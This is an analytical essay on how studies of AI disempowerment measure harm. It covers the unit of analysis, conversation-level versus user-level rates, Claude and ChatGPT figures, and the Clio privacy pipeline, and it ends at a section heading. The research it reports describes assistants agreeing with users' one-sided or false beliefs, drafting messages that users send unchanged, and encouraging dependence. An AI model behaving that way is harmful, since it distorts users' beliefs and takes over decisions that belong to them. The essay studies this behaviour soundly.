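# Single Conversations or User Trajectories: The Unit of Analysis in Studies of AI Disempowerment

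## What disempowerment studies measure, and why they stop at one conversation

Much of the use of AI assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, is for practical work like programming. A growing share is for personal matters, such as health worries, quarrels, and decisions about whom to live with. Researchers have begun to measure whether this personal use leaves people with worse beliefs and decisions that are less their own, a harm they call disempowerment.

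Measuring disempowerment requires a unit of analysis, the thing researchers rate and count. The unit can be a message, a conversation (one chat thread between a user and an assistant), or a user trajectory (all of one user's conversations over a period, in order). The central study in this field rated conversations. An invented case shows why the choice matters.

Suppose a person whose relationship is failing has forty separate chats with an assistant over five months. In the early chats, the person asks whether a partner's text message was rude. By the tenth, the person asks whether the partner is manipulative, and the assistant, having heard only one side of the story, agrees that it sounds that way. Later the person asks what to say, then asks for exact wording and sends some of it unchanged. In the thirty-first chat, the person asks for help finding an apartment. Someone who read all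 forty chats in order could form a view on whether the assistant had taken over the person's thinking about the relationship, but someone who read one chat at random would probably see a user who wanted help with a text message.

### What counts as disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions go against those values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves the user in any of these directions. Values here are principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences.

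Disempowerment in this sense is narrower than the everyday idea of weakened judgment, because it concerns what happens to a person, not what they can still do. A person with good judgment can be disempowered on a single occasion, for example by submitting a public comment that an assistant drafted and that misstates their position. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see things accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. On this account, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they rely on a phone has lost a skill but no power. Thinking through a relationship may well be a skill that counts, but it is hard to see how one chat could show that a person had lost it.

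Transcripts rarely show what a user deeply values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of the three outcomes. It compares this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, and so has the power to override the patient's interests, whether or not the doctor ever does.

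Disempowerment potential comes in three kinds. Reality distortion potential means that the assistant may lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by agreeing without question that the user's partner is manipulative. Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands over a moral question, such as whether it would be wrong to leave. Action distortion potential means that the user hands over a decision or an act that depends on their values. The standard example is a user who sends a breakup message word for word as the assistant wrote it. Actualized disempowerment means that there are signs the harm took place, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

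They also rate four amplifying factors, conditions that are not disempowerment but may make it more likely. Authority projection means treating the assistant as a superior or definitive guide. Attachment is a strong emotional bond with it. Reliance and dependency means needing it to get through ordinary life. Vulnerability covers users in distress, from isolation to acute crisis. The researchers chose these four partly because they could spot them in a single transcript.

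That last criterion suggests how much the unit of analysis shaped the study. Sharma and colleagues write that they would like to measure every form of disempowerment, but "privacy restrictions" confine them to single transcripts, so they define empowerment within a given situation.

### How the study rated 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of potential and four amplifying factors. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs of actualization. Finally,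 the model wrote short descriptions of what the user and assistant did, software grouped the descriptions by similarity, and a model summarized each group.

Severe ratings were rare. Anthropic, in its own summary of the paper, gives them as odds:

| What the model rated | Severe in about |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 |
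| Action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 |

The first row is the study's headline figure, 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. By the study's calculation, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Milder ratings were far more common. Action distortion potential, the rarest of the three at the severe level, reached the moderate level in about 1 conversation in 113. Ratings also varied widely by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, so the person with the failing relationship is asking about the kind of topic with the highest ratings.

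The model detected actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), actualized action distortion in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), and no actualized value judgment distortion. Sharma and colleagues argue persuasively that these figures are probably lower bounds. If a person sends the drafted message, regrets it, and says so in a new chat the next day, the first chat shows no sign of a problem. Others never find out that anything went wrong, since most of the users who had apparently acted on a false belief continued to believe it.

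To check the model's ratings, a human labeler rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. The model matched the human exactly in 74% of them and came within one step in 96%. The 96% figure is generous for a four-step scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, and the headline rates depend on where the line between them falls. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step discarded about 12% of those that the full rating would have marked moderate or severe on at least one scale. For actualization, the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to test against. They warn readers not to treat the results as high-precision estimates, and reading them as orders of magnitude seems about right.

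None of this bears on the forty chats, though. A perfect rater, given the same transcripts one by one, would still have rated conversations.

### What the privacy tool does with a conversation

The study used Clio, a system Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024), and Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. The twenty-second of the forty conversations, in which the person asks for the wording of a message to their partner, can illustrate how the system works.

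First the system extracts "facets", which are single attributes of the conversation. A simple program can extract some of them, such as the number of turns. For open questions, such as what the user wants, a model writes an answer of at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. The twenty-second chat might be summarized as "The user asked for help writing a message to a partner about separating."

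Next, software converts that sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, in which sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts all the sentences into *k* groups. It assigns each sentence to the nearest group center, recalculates the centers, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of *k* secret because people who abuse the service could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice by not forming its own group.

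The system then drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few distinct accounts, which is the step that matters most here. Tamkin and colleagues do not give the minimum, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how to extract private information from such tools, uses 50 chats as an example. A model names and describes each remaining cluster, using a sample of 50 sentences from inside it and 50 of the nearest ones outside, so that the description shows what sets the cluster apart. Another model pass removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Finally, the system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad themes to narrow ones.

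At the end, a researcher sees the names and descriptions of clusters and the number or percentage of conversations in each. The researcher can't see the twenty-second chat, the sentence about it, or any sign of whose it was. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the raw chats and 1.5% of the one-conversation summaries. An automated auditor gave every cluster description one of the two safest scores on its five-point scale.

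The disempowerment study calculated its percentages by counting severity ratings and used clustering to describe what happened in those conversations. The descriptions deserve more caution than the percentages. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which gives guidance to outside researchers, warns that cluster descriptions tend to overstate problems, and that the accuracy figures from 2024 cover facets about a conversation's topic, not ones that judge the assistant's behavior or the user's emotional state. Sharma and colleagues also noticed during development that summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

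To enforce a minimum number of distinct accounts, the system must hold something that identifies the account behind each conversation. The pipeline therefore contains the information needed to show that forty chats belong to one person, but the research version uses it to discard results. Forty near-identical chats from one user count as one account, so they are dropped unless enough other people had similar chats. If enough did, the forty are split among clusters, such as interpreting a partner's behavior, drafting messages or finding an apartment, and the output doesn't link them.

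Linking conversations from the same user would therefore not seem to require Anthropic to collect anything new, only to make different use of information the system already accesses.

### Law, company policy and design

Sharma and colleagues don't explain what the "privacy restrictions" are. When they describe how they handled the data, they cite Anthropic's privacy policies and the Clio framework, but no statute. The phrase could refer to a legal prohibition, a promise by the company, or the way the tool works. A law would be hard to change, but the company could revise its policy or rebuild the tool.

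Anthropic traces chats to accounts when it has a reason to, and its safety team already acts on patterns that no single transcript contains. When staff use Clio to look for abuse, they switch off the cluster minimums and the privacy audit, and Tamkin and colleagues state that the results "can be linked back to individual accounts". Only a small number of authorized staff may see them. In one case, Clio surfaced a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic, from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators looked into the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

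Anthropic promises users that when it uses Clio for research or to study aggregate usage, employees have no access to raw conversations and the analysis covers only broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual". This policy is the most direct obstacle to studying user trajectories, but its scope is debatable. A program that rated each user's chats in order, and released only a total across a million users, would in some sense be analyzing individuals. But Clio already processes individual conversations in much the same way, and that is not generally considered reading them.

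Two other practices suggest that the policy is somewhat flexible. For a report on its programming tool, Claude Code, Anthropic used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, so its researchers can at least count users as well as sessions. Anthropic also tells people who sign up for research interviews, in advance, that it may link their answers to privacy-preserving summaries of their use of Claude and may analyze repeat interviews together to see how their views change.

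The facets also describe one conversation at a time, so researchers can't ask whether a user's tenth chat differs from the first. Random sampling adds another obstacle. A user who has forty chats over five months averages about two a week, so a one-week sample of conversations might include one of those or neither. Even a researcher with full permission to link accounts would find few trajectories in data gathered this way. Sampling users first and then taking all of their conversations would fix this. In the pilot program of spring 2026, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR put their own questions to the tool, but each study again drew a fresh sample from its own window of time. Anthropic notes in the appendix that it would have to revisit its privacy threat model if it ever supported longitudinal research, which follows the same users over time.

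The law mostly affects what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic says it aims to release only anonymous data, and it takes its tests for anonymity from draft guidelines of the European Data Protection Board and from the UK's data protection regulator. Those tests cover what an outsider could work out from published data, and do not forbid a company to link a user's chats on its own servers. Even if a company is allowed to link chats to stop abuse, it might not be allowed to link them to study relationships, because European law ties the use of personal data to the purpose for which a company collected it. Lawyers might well object to linking chats for research in some countries. But on the public evidence, the restriction looks like a company policy that engineers built into a tool, and one that Anthropic could change.

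Limited retention is another barrier, and it too depends largely on company rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a conversation from its back-end storage within 30 days after a user deletes it. Anthropic's notice of changed consumer terms describes a 30-day retention period for users who do not let it train models on their chats, and a new five-year period for those who do. Only the longer period is enough to cover a five-month trajectory, and it applies only to users who agreed to training, who may differ from those who refused.

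Sharma and colleagues ran into this when they wanted to look back over a year. Ordinary Claude.ai data did not last long enough, so they turned to more than 500,000 interactions on which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, where they found disempowerment potential rising for reasons they could not pin down. Feedback of this kind lasts much longer. On a help page archived in October 2025, Anthropic says that it stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and that it separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. The record with the longest reach is thus one from which the company has removed the link between a conversation and its user. (Ratings can outlast text as well. Under rules from July 2024, Anthropic kept flagged prompts for at most two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for seven.)

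Sharma and colleagues list the study of conversations in isolation among their main limitations. They call it "consequential" because some inferences, particularly about whether users acted on advice, need context from several conversations. Their theory also supports looking beyond single conversations, since they argue that a person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and that repeated instances compound. For future work, they ask for user interviews, randomized trials and analysis of transcripts across multiple sessions. Anthropic writes in its summary of the paper that its own safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss what emerges over time. It adds that studying disempowerment at the level of the user could help it build safeguards that respond to sustained patterns.

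## What a share of conversations says about a share of people

Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations. This does not mean that fewer than one user in a thousand had such a conversation, because the share of users could be several times smaller or twenty times larger. Similarly, their estimate of 76,000 such conversations a day on a large chatbot could reflect 76,000 new people every day or a much smaller group who keep coming back.

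### From a conversation rate to a user rate

Suppose an assistant has a million users, and each of them has *n* = 20 conversations over some period, which makes 20 million in all. If a proportion *p* = 0.076% of the conversations are severe, there are 15,200 severe ones. The number of people who had at least one depends on how those 15,200 fall:

| How the severe conversations fall | People with at least one | Share of users |
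|---|---|---|
| Only on people whose every conversation is severe | 760 | 0.076% |
| At random, whoever is chatting | about 15,090 | 1.51% |
| Never twice on the same person | 15,200 | 1.52% |

In the first row, each affected person has twenty severe conversations, so the user rate equals the conversation rate. In the last row, each affected person has only one, so the user rate is *np*, the maximum. The middle row assumes that every conversation has the same chance *p* of being severe, independently of the others. The probability that a user has no severe conversations is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 98.5% for *n* = 20, and the share of users with at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This share is close to the maximum because severe conversations are so rare that chance would give only about 110 of the million users more than one.

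A single formula covers all three rows:

share of users with a severe conversation = *np* / *m*

Here *m* is the average number of severe conversations among the people who had any. A company knows *n* from its own traffic, and a study like Sharma and colleagues' estimates *p*. Finding *m* requires linking each user's conversations. If *m* were 3, the answer would be about 0.5%.

A user rate also means little unless the period is stated. If the period doubles, each user has forty conversations. The share of users with a severe conversation stays at 0.076% if the same few people have all of them, but rises to about 3% if they are spread randomly across users. The conversation rate would be 0.076% either way, so tracking it from month to month would not show whether the problem was reaching new people.

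### When some people chat far more than others

In practice, some users chat with an assistant far more often than others. Suppose the million users still have 20 million conversations in total, but 100,000 heavy users have 110 each and the other 900,000 have 10 each. There are still 15,200 severe conversations, and 139 heavy users could account for all of them. That is 0.014% of users, less than a fifth of *p*, so the conversation rate is not even a lower bound on the user rate. The upper limit is still 1.52% of users, so the same published percentage is compatible with anything from 139 to 15,200 people.

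Those 139 people are unlikely to exist, since even someone in serious trouble presumably also has conversations about everyday things. In the more ordinary case, where severe conversations fall at random, unequal use barely changes the share of users who have one, from 1.51% to 1.48%. But more than half of those users now come from the tenth of users with the most conversations. Someone with 110 conversations has about an 8% chance of at least one severe conversation, compared with less than 1% for someone with 10.

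Heavy users also tend to be overrepresented in a random sample of conversations, because the chance of drawing a given person's conversation is proportional to how many that person has. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. Similarly, a college that asks its students how large their classes are will get a higher average than its records show, because large classes contain more students to ask. In the example, the heavy tenth produces 55% of all conversations. The average user has 20 conversations, but the person behind a randomly drawn conversation has 65 on average. In general, the second average exceeds the first by the variance in conversations per user divided by the first average.

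*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that followed 9,586 newly registered users of Agnes AI, a chatbot from Singapore, for 18 days. Users averaged 1.7 sessions and about 11 rounds, where a round is a user's message and the replies to it. The number of rounds varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 41. These figures imply that a session drawn at random belongs on average to someone with 6.4 sessions, and a random round to someone with about 170 rounds. The size of these gaps is specific to newcomers on one small platform, but sampling by session or round overrepresents heavier users wherever people differ in how much they chat.

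The 0.076% figure can still be correct as a conversation rate, but it weights each user's rate by how many conversations they have. If heavy users also have higher rates, it overstates the average user's rate. For example, if 0.02% of light users' conversations and 0.122% of heavy users' conversations are severe, the overall conversation rate is again 0.076%, but the average user's rate is only 0.03%.

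### Why a random sample breaks up trajectories

If Anthropic dropped every privacy rule and drew a random 1% of all conversations over five months, with account names attached, the chance that two given conversations by the same user would both be in the sample would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. For the person with the failing relationship and forty chats, there is a 67% chance that the sample contains none of them, a 27% chance that it contains exactly one, and a 6% chance that it contains two or more. Even two sampled chats might be the seventh and the thirty-first, with none of the chats between them.

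Drawing 1% of users instead would keep each person's chats together and give researchers about as many transcripts to rate. But one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so twenty chats from one user carry less information about the whole platform than twenty chats from twenty users. This makes the overall conversation rate less precise. For a study of user trajectories, that loss of precision seems well worth accepting.

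OpenAI has sampled both messages and users. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, worked mainly from a random sample of messages, which suited their question of what people use the product for. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a set of usage statistics updated in October 2026, also rests on a sample of messages. To study how people's use changes, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sampled 0.1% of the users who had opened accounts between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, and followed their activity until the end of May. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second result requires each user's history, because a random sample of messages can't show what someone has tried before. The study counted messages and tasks and did not measure harm,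 but a study of disempowerment could sample users in the same way.

### Where one conversation ends and the next begins

The value of *n* depends on both how much someone uses an assistant and how often they start a new thread. Some people keep one long thread, while others open a new one for every question. If the person with the failing relationship had typed the same words into a single thread, a study that counts conversations would have counted one instead of forty.

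Agnes AI gave each user one permanent thread, so Li and colleagues had to decide where to divide it. They started a new session whenever at least 30 minutes passed between rounds, which turned 9,586 threads into 16,511 sessions. If ten users had each had one severe exchange, 0.104% of threads but only 0.061% of sessions would contain one, even though the users and their words would be the same.

The length of the gap is also a judgment call. Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with a user who asks for a product image for a coffee brand, comes back 40 minutes later to talk about a personal problem, and after another 47 minutes asks a factual question about the Philippines. The 30-minute rule splits this into three sessions, but a 60-minute rule would count it as one.

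Li and colleagues compared a warm, empathetic version of the chatbot with a neutral one. Their main results barely changed when they repeated the analysis with gaps of 60 and 90 minutes. The warm version raised the number of sessions by 8.1%, 7.3% or 7.1%, depending on the gap. This suggests that the choice of gap matters little when comparing two randomly assigned groups, since the same rule divides both groups' threads. An absolute rate like 0.076% could still depend on the gap, because it has no second group to cancel out the effect of the rule.

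Rates can also change because people chat more. In the same experiment, the warm version raised the number of rounds by 24%. If a friendlier assistant led people to send 24% more messages while the number of severe messages stayed the same, the severe share of messages would fall by about a fifth without making anyone better off.

Where one conversation ends and the next begins also affects the ratings. On the scale that Sharma and colleagues used, action distortion potential is moderate when a user regularly hands over significant decisions, and severe when the user hands over many decisions across different areas of life. Both levels describe patterns, and a long transcript can show more of a pattern than a short one. One of their cluster summaries describes assistants writing romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation. If someone asked for the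 same messages in a fresh chat each time, the rater would see dozens of short transcripts and might rate each one mild. Two people could therefore rely on the assistant equally and get different ratings because one starts new chats more often. This could raise or lower the headline rate, since long threads make severe ratings more likely but add fewer conversations to the total.

Longer conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in a thousand, and a single flag is enough to mark the whole conversation, it will wrongly mark about 1% of ten-message conversations and 9.5% of hundred-message ones. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when they searched conversations for emotional content in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. As a check,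 they scored long conversations by the chance that a fixed number of randomly chosen messages would include a flagged one. With this scoring, heavier users in their companion trial still scored higher, but the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's because they tended to have longer conversations.

### OpenAI's figures for users and messages

OpenAI has published estimates in two units for the same week's traffic. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post from October of that year, the company estimated how many of its weekly users, and how many of their messages, showed signs of three kinds of risk. Gizmodo, a technology news site, converted the suicide figures into about 1.2 million people and nine million messages. Those numbers imply totals of about 800 million weekly users and 18 billion messages, from which the last column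 of this table follows:

| Sign of risk | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Flagged messages per flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 4.5 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 3 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | at most 7.5 |

Some rows are more reliable than others. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so the two measure slightly different things. For psychosis and mania, the rounding of 0.01% alone could put the figure anywhere from about 1.5 to 5 messages per user. Some people also appear in more than one row.

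The clearest comparison is for emotional attachment, where the user rate is five times the message rate. The same estimate can be correctly reported as 0.03% of messages or as 1.2 million people, so the choice of figure can reassure or alarm the public.

The pair of rates also gives a rough value for *m*, which a single rate cannot. On these totals, the average user sends between 22 and 23 messages a week. If the flagged messages had fallen at random, about 0.67% of users would have sent at least one. OpenAI's figure is 0.15%, so the messages are clearly concentrated among particular people. Unequal use can't explain much of this concentration, because at a rate of 3 in 10,000, a person would have to send thousands of messages a week before chance alone made repeated flags common.

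The figures don't show what kind of clustering this is. Four or five flagged messages could come from a single chat on one bad evening or from a chat every day of the week. Because the figures cover messages and users but not conversations, they don't give the value of *m* needed to convert the 0.076% from Claude. Clustering also doesn't show that the flags are right. OpenAI warns that a detector for something this rare has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, much as a screening test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. False alarms can also cluster, since a novelist who spends a week on a delusional narrator might set off the detector many times.

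Even a good count of users for one week doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people show signs of emotional attachment every week, the share over a year is still 0.15% of users. If each week's group were a fresh random draw from a stable population of users, the share would be about 7.5%. The first case would be a lasting problem for a small group and the second a common experience that passes, and they would presumably call for different safeguards. OpenAI would have to link users from week to week to tell the two apart. The company also expects its estimates to change materially as its methods and users change, and the current estimates are more than a year old.

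### What OpenAI found when it linked conversations

Phang and colleagues did link conversations over a longer period. Starting in late 2024, they studied people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with the model aloud in real time. Each day they took the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added any new ones to a group of "power users", whom they followed for the rest of the study. They also drew a random sample of voice users for comparison.

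The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt with one question about a conversation for a language model to answer. Some questions are about the user, such as whether the person is seeking emotional support or prefers the chatbot to people, and others are about the assistant, such as whether it calls the user "honey". The model made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. No human read the conversations. The system kept only the categories it assigned, linked to an internal user identifier, which was enough to put one person's results in order.

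The main analysis covered the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. It measured the share of each person's conversations that each classifier flagged. On most classifiers, this share was at or near zero for most people, often below 1%. A classifier flagged conversations regularly only for the top tenth of people, and for a small number it flagged more than half of their conversations.

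The power users also triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, in some cases more than twice as often. Because these users contribute the most conversations to a random sample, the rate across conversations overstates the average person's rate.

These results are strong evidence against the assumption that severe conversations fall at random. A person who sets off a classifier in half of twenty conversations adds ten flagged conversations but only one flagged person. If something similar holds for severe reality distortion potential, the share of users is well below the 1.5% that chance would give. If affected users averaged two to five severe conversations each, the share would be between 0.3% and 0.8%. These figures are only illustrations, because a pet name or a request for comfort may be harmless, and heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024 may differ greatly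 from everyone who used Claude in December 2025.

The top tenth in this study is a tenth of people who were already among the heaviest voice users, so we can infer little from it about what share of all ChatGPT users has an intense emotional bond with the product. The researchers chose this group deliberately, arguing that effects on so few people may not show up at all in a platform-wide average or sample, and the arithmetic of rare events supports their argument.

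Linking conversations by user also let the researchers compare people's behavior with what they said about themselves. The researchers received 4,076 responses to a short survey and could match about 400 of them to users in the English-language group. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers in a larger share of their conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up, and they may not be typical even of heavy users.

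Finally, the researchers looked at change over time. For each power user with at least 14 days of activity, roughly half the group, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a given classifier and fitted a straight line to those daily shares. Most of the lines were flat or sloped downward, but a few people's rose. The downward slopes are hard to interpret because people joined the group on a day when they were using voice mode unusually heavily, and people selected at a peak often decline afterward anyway. Phang and colleagues knew too little about the people whose emotional use grew to say whether the cause was the model's behavior or something else in their lives, such as a breakup.

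## Harms that unfold across several conversations

A few of the heavy ChatGPT users whom OpenAI followed showed more and more signs of emotional use over time, a change that no rating of a single conversation could have detected. Disempowerment could build up across conversations in at least four ways, each of which could be present even if every conversation looked fine when read alone.

| Pattern | What happens across conversations | Data needed to detect it |
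|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Use rises, other sources of help fall away, and the person copes badly without the assistant | Dated records of use, the person's account of where else they turn, and a period without the assistant |
| Drift in judgment | The person's own judgments move away from an earlier baseline | The person's answers to the same questions before and after, ideally with a comparison group |
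| Cumulative reliance | Many small delegations add up across areas of life | Linked conversations, with the decision and area of life in each, and some idea of what the person still decides alone |
| Delayed consequences | Advice in one conversation leads to an outcome or regret that comes up in a later one | Linked conversations or follow-up interviews, over a period long enough for results to appear |

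Linking a user's conversations would greatly help researchers detect cumulative reliance and delayed consequences. Detecting dependence and drift also requires information that people don't normally type into a chat.

Researchers use the word "dependence" for different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review from July 2026, groups six studies under psychological and emotional dependence, one of which uses a theory of love while another looks at low self-esteem and escapism. Usage logs cover only the first part of the definition in the table, because only the person can say whether they have stopped asking friends. Rising use is weak evidence by itself, since new ChatGPT users tend to send more messages as the months pass, and most of them have presumably found more things to do with it.

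To learn how someone copes without the assistant, researchers need a period when it is unavailable. Sometimes a company's change to its product provides one. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on an online forum described grief, anger and loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens these reactions to withdrawal, though not necessarily to a diagnosable disorder. People who post about losing a feature are probably the ones who minded most. Researchers can also arrange an absence themselves. In an experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, regular users gave up AI assistants for two weeks and on average felt less lonely.

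Measuring drift in a person's judgment requires a baseline, and a chat history rarely contains a good one. In the example of forty chats about a failing relationship, the person first asks whether a text message was rude and later whether the partner is manipulative. The person's judgment could have drifted, or the partner could have started behaving worse. The first chat is also a poor baseline because people often start one when they are already in doubt. Researchers could get a better baseline by asking people a question before they receive any advice, such as how much they trust their partner, and repeating it months later. People change their minds for many reasons, so a comparison group helps to isolate the assistant's influence. Even drift that the assistant caused could be an improvement if the person's first judgment was wrong.

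Sharma and colleagues could detect actualized value judgment distortion only when a user recognized it within the same conversation, which may be why they found none. They compare this harm to the way people gradually "lose themselves" in a relationship and realize it years later.

Studying single conversations catches some consequences, but mostly fast ones. One cluster summary covers about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately and said so in the same thread. Linking each user's conversations would recover later regrets if people returned to the assistant to talk about them. It would miss anyone who blamed the assistant and stopped using it, and that group may include some of the worst outcomes. Later regret also doesn't prove that the advice was at fault, since a relationship might have ended anyway.

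### How the severity scale handles repetition

The severity scale in the disempowerment study uses many words about repetition. For value judgment distortion potential, a user who "occasionally" seeks the assistant's opinion on values counts as mild, one who "regularly" uses it for value judgments counts as moderate, and one who "systematically" hands over moral judgment counts as severe. These words ordinarily describe what a person does over weeks or months, as does "across domains", which the scale uses for severe action distortion potential.

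The rater sees only one transcript, so the full instructions define their terms by counts within a conversation. Moderate action distortion potential typically requires three or more delegations. Repetition is dense if it occurs at least once every 5 to 10 messages, and anything rarer than once in 20 messages generally isn't a pattern unless the conversation is very long or the stakes are very high. For value judgments, one sign of the severe level is a user deferring to the assistant in three or more major areas of life.

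One of the examples in the instructions shows how much this depends on the way people divide their chats. Over several weeks, a user sends about 30 messages in one conversation: 8 about guilt over a divorce, 7 about parenting, 6 about the ethics of a career, 5 about politics and 4 about money. The user also says they trust the assistant's judgment more than their own. The instructions class this as severe because of its breadth and that statement. If the user had opened a new chat for each topic, each conversation would have covered only one area of life. The eight messages about the divorce would have resembled another example, eight messages about a family conflict over a sister's wedding, which the instructions class as moderate. The same messages would probably have made up five conversations with mostly lower ratings instead of one rated severe.

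A severe rating for reality distortion potential depends less on repetition, because a single reply can qualify if it confirms a wildly implausible belief when the stakes are very high. The headline figure of 0.076% is therefore probably less sensitive to how people divide their chats than the figures for values and actions. This fits the published rates, in which moderate ratings outnumbered severe ones by about 5 to 1 for reality distortion potential, 10 to 1 for value judgment distortion potential and 53 to 1 for action distortion potential. Few single transcripts may be broad enough to show someone handing over decisions in many areas of life, or few people may do so. We can't tell which from ratings of separate conversations.

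The instructions for authority projection tell the rater to go by what users explicitly say and not to treat heavy use as a warning sign. This sensibly limits guesswork when the rater has only one transcript. But a person who comes back every day with one calm question, and never remarks on the habit, gives the rater almost nothing to mark.

### Two users with the same ratings

Suppose two people, Nora and Pete, each have thirty conversations with an assistant over three months. A perfect rater marks all sixty as mild for action distortion potential and finds nothing else of concern. Nora asks about a different small decision each time, such as whether to answer a colleague tonight, how to turn down an invitation, or which of two evening classes to take. All thirty of Pete's conversations are about planning his wedding, including the seating, the order of the speeches, and a better word for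 a line in his vows.

Neither Nora nor Pete adds to the rate of severe conversations. Linking each person's conversations would not distinguish the two if the researchers kept only the ratings, because both histories would consist of thirty mild ratings and no moderate or severe ones. To tell them apart, a rater has to read each history as a whole, or at least record what every delegation was about. The rater might then find that Nora delegated decisions in eight areas of life, while Pete delegated them in only one and stopped on the day of the wedding.

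The breadth of Nora's requests doesn't prove that she has a problem. She presumably made thousands of decisions in those three months. The thirty she brought to the assistant could be a trivial share, or they could include nearly every one she found hard. Her transcripts leave out the decisions she made alone, so even a complete chat history can't show what share of her decisions, hard or easy, she brought to the assistant.

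### What a single conversation can show

The worst cases of dependence may be clear from a single transcript. Sharma and colleagues describe one cluster in which users consulted Claude about health, legal trouble, parenting and work in 40 to more than 300 exchanges, and asked questions such as whether to shower or eat first. They dismissed other sources of help, worried about hitting message limits, and kept coming back after saying they would act on their own. Of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter came from people whose other support had collapsed. In an attachment cluster, some people used Claude for up to eight hours a day, and roughly half called the pattern a problem while continuing it.

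A rater can learn all of this without seeing a user's other transcripts. But the evidence depends on users being willing to describe their habits, and those who do may differ from those who don't. It also shows a user's current state, not how that state has changed. Someone who says they can't get through the day without the assistant may have struggled just as much before they had one. Strong words are also not always literal. In a cluster of romantic relationships with Claude, users explicitly called the relationship real in only somewhat more than half of the cases.

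Memory features carry some of a user's past into each new conversation. TechRadar's *I looked into how AI chatbots respond to emotions* lists memory for preferences and history among the design choices that make a chatbot feel like a person. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes memory in companion apps as one of several cues that can give users a sense of a continuing relationship. Some Claude users built their own memory by writing documents about their companion's identity and keeping shared journals, and they devised checks to confirm that a new session was still "him". A rater could learn a lot about the preceding months from a transcript that begins with such a document.

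An assistant's memory contains what the user or the software saved, not a record of how the user's judgment changed. It could even hide a gradual change. If the assistant saves the conclusion of the tenth chat, that the user's partner is manipulative, it may take that conclusion for granted in the eleventh. The user no longer has to ask and the assistant no longer has to agree, so the later transcript could look milder than the one in which the belief took hold. Memory might also protect people. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that remembers a user's values could be less likely to distort them.

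### Change within conversations

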